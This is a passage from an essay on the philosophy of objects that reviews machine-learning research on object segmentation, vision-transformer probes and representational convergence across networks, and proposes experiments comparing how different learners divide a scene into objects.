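A computer-made scene has slots because a programmer wrote them. To apply the theorem to a photograph of a garden, which has no such slots, we have to assume that the world produces images from separate objects in the required way, and this already assumes an answer to what the objects in the garden are. A nihilist can make the same assumption about simples arranged dogwise, so the theorem doesn't help decide whether dogs exist.

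If two learners meet Brady and colleagues' conditions on the same pictures, each must match the generator, so they must also match each other. This holds even if their inner workings are very different, provided they have the same pixels and the right number of slots. The result only covers cases where each pixel depends on at most one slot, so a pixel in a dog's tail can't depend on one slot for the tail and another for the whole dog. Brady and colleagues leave parts nested in wholes to future work.

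They also acknowledge that the rule of one slot per pixel fails for reflections, translucent things and the edges where one object hides another. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the rule with a looser one, that parts of the same thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things. For example, if we move the front half of a car, we have to move the back half too to still have a car, but we can move the whole car without changing the street.

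Interactions between slots can be graded using the derivatives of pixel brightness. Let a and b be numbers from two different slots. If no pixel depends on both, there is no interaction. If a pixel's brightness is a + b, as when a window adds a faint reflection to the view behind it, changing a doesn't alter the effect of changing b. If the brightness is a × b, changing a does alter that effect. The theorem still holds if interactions between objects stay at one of these levels and every object has parts that interact at a higher one. The proof covers these three levels, and the 2023 theorem is the case with no interaction.

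The idea was tested on computer-made scenes of up to six objects, using a version of the Rand index that gives about zero for chance agreement. A program that penalised unnecessary interactions and unused numbers scored 93.6% on simple shapes, up from 80.5% without the penalties, and 96.5% on solid shapes with reflections, up from 92.7%.

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that a program can separate objects it has never seen together, such as red squares and blue triangles that it has seen only in separate pictures. The proof assumes that the program draws each slot on its own, adds the drawings together, and practises on new combinations of slots it already has. The objects in the generator still determine which separation counts as correct.

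### Which patches belong together

Natural photographs have no generator that defines their objects, so researchers who study them usually compare programs with people. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) examined vision transformers, programs that divide a picture into small square patches and represent each patch as a long list of numbers, which they revise in stages called layers. Li and colleagues used 1,369 patches per picture. Using networks that had finished learning, they trained a small separate program, called a probe, to judge from the numbers for two patches whether both lay on the same object.

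| Network | What it learned from | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (Large) | Matching different views of the same picture | 90.2% |
| Supervised network | Pictures with labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 76.3% |

Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" would score 72.6%. The probe for DINOv2 makes nearly two thirds fewer errors, although DINOv2 was trained without object labels.

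The probe, however, learned from outlines that people had drawn for a collection of photographs called ADE20K. Its success shows that DINOv2's numbers contain enough information to reproduce people's outlines. The numbers may also contain enough to reproduce other divisions, and a probe trained on trogs might do fairly well too.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that DINOv2 itself uses this information. When they shuffled the component that the probe relied on among the patches of each picture, a score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network got worse at its own training task. These results make it less likely that the grouping came from the probe alone. But shuffling may also have damaged other information, since the method assumes that the component can be cleanly separated from the rest.

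One test picture showed two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The network's early layers grouped patches of the picture by surface appearance. Its middle layers grouped them by individual object, and its later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. So one network can divide the same picture into things in several ways, and an experimenter who compares it with people has to choose a layer.

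A high average can also hide large failures. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe recognised two patches as belonging to the same object 97.5% of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time when it covered 64 or more. The cause was mostly distance. In one test with the newer DINOv3, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" fell from 0.69 for nearby patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, even though every pair shared an object. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the decline appeared with three kinds of probe and two collections of photographs.

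Singal points out that some decline is expected, since nearby patches look alike. The decline is still a problem for reading a list of objects off the network, because the probe may join patch 1 to patch 2 and patch 2 to patch 3 without joining 1 to 3. No sorting of patches into separate objects has that pattern. We could add a rule that patches belong together whenever a chain of joined patches links them, much like Spelke's principle of cohesion. This would group all the patches of a long dog, but if the probe made one mistake where the dog touches the trunk, the same rule would join the whole dog to the whole tree.

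The probe was also worse at telling apart objects of the same class, such as two dogs. It correctly classified patches as coming from different objects about 12 or 13 percentage points less often than when the objects were of different classes. Simply comparing how similar the patches were gave a gap about half as large. Hiding part of an object made no difference once Singal had matched the objects for size. The probe grouped a mug's handle with the mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug, but it was trained on outlines of whole objects, so this result may reflect its training more than the network.

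### Parts, robots and look-alikes

Other programs produce outlines without a probe. In the best-known design, called slot attention, a small number of slots compete for the features of a picture until each covers one region. These programs often divide things more finely than people do. In *SOLD* (2024), which uses slots to teach robots to move blocks, most slots picked out separate objects, but three divided the robot into parts. Someone counting robots would call this a mistake, but it may well be the better division for a program that has to control the gripper's jaws.

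In *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery*, Foo, Hsu and Lee (2025) argue that programs which cluster similar features tend to find parts rather than whole objects, because a dog's ear may contrast more with its back than its back does with the grass. Their program starts with small regions and joins neighbouring ones that recur in the same arrangement in many pictures. On two standard collections of natural photographs, its outlines were closer to people's than those of nine other methods. For those tests, the researchers also decided how many objects every method should look for, setting the number at six per picture.

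Recurrence is a sensible clue, but it depends on what the pictures show. If every photograph of a horse included a rider in the same position, the program would treat the horse and rider as one object. Infants have a similar difficulty, as Spelke noted, but they can see the two move separately once the rider gets off.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compared slot programs with large segmentation programs, which had been trained to outline things in other images and had no further training on the test scenes. The large programs did much better on two sets of computer-generated scenes, and the paper concludes that they have largely solved the problem of dividing scenes into objects. That may be right for an engineer who needs outlines, but it isn't independent evidence that different learners converge on the same objects, because one of these programs, Segment Anything,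 learned from masks that people had helped to make.

Slot programs can also follow objects through time. *iSEE* (2026) describes one that learned from unlabelled video and could return an object to its own slot after the object had been hidden for a long time. When the camera stayed still, it did almost as well as a tracker trained on labelled identities. But while an object was hidden, its slot sometimes switched to a similar-looking object and stayed with it, so the program in effect treated the two objects as one.

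### Three answers to one click

Suppose a person clicks on the tip of a dog's ear and asks a program to outline "the object". She might mean the tip, the ear or the dog. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, responds to an ambiguous click with three masks, usually for a whole, a part and a subpart. Offering several answers seems right, because the click doesn't show which one she wants.

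To judge whether two learners agree, it is better to compare lists of masks, as with the six patches, than single masks. If one learner outlines the ear and another outlines the dog, comparing single masks counts them as disagreeing, but they may give the same list if we ask each for three.

Several answers can be defensible even if others aren't. The three masks for the ear would normally fit inside one another, and none would include the tree. A universalist accepts far more objects at that spot, including one made up of the ear and the highest leaf, so she can't explain why the program gave only these three by saying that it found what exists there. People's interests probably explain part of the selection, since owners talk about ears and dogs, and vets also talk about the tips of ears. The way a dog moves explains part of it too. The masks alone don't show how much each contributed,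 because the program learned from people who responded to both.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other research compares networks directly with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They named the idea after Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of things on the wall of a cave, because they regard pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

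Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes how Huh tested this. He gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision networks and the pictures' captions to 11 language networks. Each network turned each item into a long list of numbers. Researchers compare networks by checking whether they place the same items close together, because the hundredth number in one network's list has nothing to do with the hundredth in another's. Two networks are similar in this respect if, for example, both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "jellyfish". Huh found that the similarity rose steadily as the networks became more capable.

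Critics question the choice of data. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's captions are designed to contain much the same information as its pictures, whereas most of what we encounter is harder to translate. He pointed out that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language networks, warned that a result from one dataset may not hold for a more unusual one. Researchers also have to choose which layers to compare and which of many measures to use. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis, replied that finding what networks share explains more than listing their differences. That is a fair reason to look for similarities, but it doesn't show how common they are.

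The paper that proposes the hypothesis also acknowledges that learners with different senses may never arrive at identical representations. Touch, for example, could convey the shapes of things but not their colours.

Later tests covered chemistry and biology. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* compared 49 networks for molecules, materials and proteins. The protein networks were strongly alike, but networks that represented molecules and materials in different ways were only modestly alike. A network's training data mattered more than its design, whereas Hebart's study of vision networks found that neither explained which features recur. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven networks that predict the forces between atoms. These networks organise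 information about an atom's surroundings in very similar ways despite differences in design and data.

These agreements about chemistry are impressive, but they are weak evidence about how learners find objects, because networks that predict forces receive the atoms and their positions as input. They never have to work out where one atom ends and another begins.

### Why similar distances can hide different boundaries

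The measures behind the Platonic hypothesis compare whole pictures or sentences. Two networks could agree that a picture of a dog beside a tree resembles a picture of a dog beside a fence, and still disagree about whether the collar is part of the dog.

The problem extends beyond the size of the items. Suppose a program describes each picture with two numbers, d for how much dog there is and t for how much tree. A picture of a dog alone is (1, 0), a picture of a tree alone is (0, 1), and a picture of both is (1, 1). A second program uses (d + t)/√2 and (d − t)/√2. This reflects the points across a line, so every distance and angle stays the same. In both programs, the dog picture is √2 away from the tree picture, and each is 1 away from the picture of both.

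A measure based on distances therefore can't distinguish the two programs, even though the first keeps a separate number for the dog, while both of the second program's numbers depend on the dog and the tree together. In the theorem of Brady and colleagues, this is the difference between a learner that has found the two objects and one that has mixed them. It would be wrong to conclude from the measure's result that the second program recognises a trog.

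Learners can also share boundaries but differ in their distances. Two learners might draw every outline in the same place, although one thinks dogs are most like wolves and the other thinks they are most like cats. To find out whether learners share boundaries, we have to test the boundaries themselves, as the probe for patches does.

### What the learners have in common

Even if we measured the boundaries that networks draw and found that they agree, the world might not be the reason. Networks trained on the same pictures may become alike because they all learn the quirks of that collection. As Quanta Magazine explains, agreement is better evidence that the world is the reason when the networks were trained on different collections, and better still when one was trained only on pictures and the other only on text. But even that agreement might come from people, who took the pictures and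 wrote the text, often about things they had seen.

A photographer has largely picked out an object before a network receives the photograph. To photograph a dog, for example, she points the camera at it, steps back until all of it fits in the frame, and waits for it to turn round. DINOv2 is trained without labels, but it learns to give matching representations to different views of one picture, and whatever the photographer put in the middle is likely to appear in several of those views. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* observes that a network trained on raw photographs will still form a concept of apples. That is true, but people often photograph apples, usually from about arm's length, so the photographs already single them out.

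Captions add another human influence, since someone who writes "a dog by a tree" has told the network which things to separate. Shared design might matter too, as most of these networks are vision transformers, which divide a picture into equal squares. But design isn't enough on its own. Li and colleagues could tell very little from MAE's numbers about which patches shared an object, even though MAE is also a vision transformer.

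MAE is a problem for the idea that any learner that predicts its surroundings will come to divide them into objects, because it is trained to predict the hidden parts of a picture. One reply is that it can often do this from nearby colours and textures, and never has to predict what a dog will do next. Another is that it does represent objects, but in a form the probe can't read. The first reply seems more promising, and it implies that only some kinds of prediction lead a learner to objects. A learner has more reason to treat a dog as a unit if it has to predict how the dog will move.

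Even learning from movement may not lead a program to pick out objects. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that video codecs, the programs that compress films, will share our idea of bodies moving through space. But a typical codec divides each frame into rectangular blocks and records how far each block has shifted since an earlier frame. It saves space when a dog's head and back move together, without storing the dog's outline. Engineers chose the blocks, so this isn't evidence of what a codec would learn for itself, but it does show that a program can save a great deal of space by tracking moving pieces that nobody would call objects.

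### Giving a network a chick's upbringing

An experimenter can match a network's experience to an animal's, for example by simulating what one of Wood and Wood's chicks saw in its chamber and training the network on only those images, in the same order. This training uses no captions, and no photographer decides where to point the camera, although the experimenter still decides what appears on the screen.

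If the network and the chick then recognised the object from the same new angles, we could explain the chick's ability without an inherited idea of an object. If only the chick succeeded, the network might lack something that chicks inherit, or it might be a poor learner, so the experimenter should try several network designs.

Recognising an object from a new angle is a different task from finding its edges, especially when the screen shows one solid thing on a plain background. A better test would use a display that can be grouped in more than one way, like the virtual dog and trunk that always move together despite a gap, and check whether chick and network predict that one will follow when the other moves. Agreement on such a display would be more informative than agreement about a lone object, because people, chicks and networks could each have grouped it differently.

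### Small changes and hard searches

Learners that agree on ordinary pictures may still have learned different things, as shown by the classifier that mistook a slightly altered apple for a toaster. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, agreement also fails when nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. If someone repeatedly adjusts a picture until a classifier rates it as the best possible apple, the picture no longer looks like an apple to people.

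Ordinary photographs are a tiny share of all possible pictures, and a search can find pictures on which two learners differ. Agreement on thousands of photographs is therefore good evidence that the learners will agree on the next photograph, but weaker evidence that they will agree on a picture someone selected because it gets an extreme response. Fort and colleagues' multi-resolution classifiers did better on such pictures. When a search altered a picture of a cloud until one of these classifiers labelled it a mountain, it added a dark outline and used the cloud's white patches as snow. People also see the altered picture as more like a mountain.

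A similar search could test boundaries instead of kinds by looking for the smallest change that made a program group the dog's tail with the tree. If people also grouped the tail with the tree after that change, they and the program would probably be relying on similar evidence. If people saw no difference, their earlier agreement with the program would have been shallower than it looked. This matters in practice because a machine that must find the cheapest route for a trench without damaging an oak is also conducting a search, and the route it finds may run through the very place where it and the landowner draw the oak's edge differently.

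### Learners with separate histories

To test whether the world itself favours certain objects, experimenters would need learners that share the world and as little else as possible. They could put several in the same garden for a year. One might have cameras, another sonar, and another only touch and smell. One could take a reading every second and another every week. They should also have different tasks, such as predicting what moves, carrying things and finding water. None should learn from human labels, captions or photographs, and their designs should be as different as possible.

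The experimenters would also need a way to discover which objects each learner picks out without teaching it their own, so they couldn't use a probe trained on people's outlines. They could interfere with one part of the garden and record what else the learner expects to change. If they pull the dog's collar and the learner expects the head and tail to move but not the tree trunk, it has grouped the dog's parts into one object. They could test persistence by hiding something, replacing it with a look-alike, and checking whether the learner applies what it knew about the original to the replacement.

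They could then mark every grouping on a common map of the garden and compare the learners' lists, allowing for parts inside wholes. Random groupings of the same sizes would show how much agreement to expect by chance. To separate the influence of the world from that of the learners' designs, the experimenters should repeat the exercise in a second garden where different things move together, such as a dog and a post that share a hidden motor.

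Some disagreement between learners wouldn't count against convergence. A learner that takes one reading a week may never detect the dog, since the dog will be somewhere else each time, but it can still follow the oak. A more telling comparison would use learners that all have enough evidence to find the dog. If those using a camera, sonar and smell all drew the same boundaries, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to a photographer or a common ancestor. If the learner that smells kept treating the dog and its scent trail as one object, and predicted the garden just as well, good prediction would be compatible with more than one set of objects.
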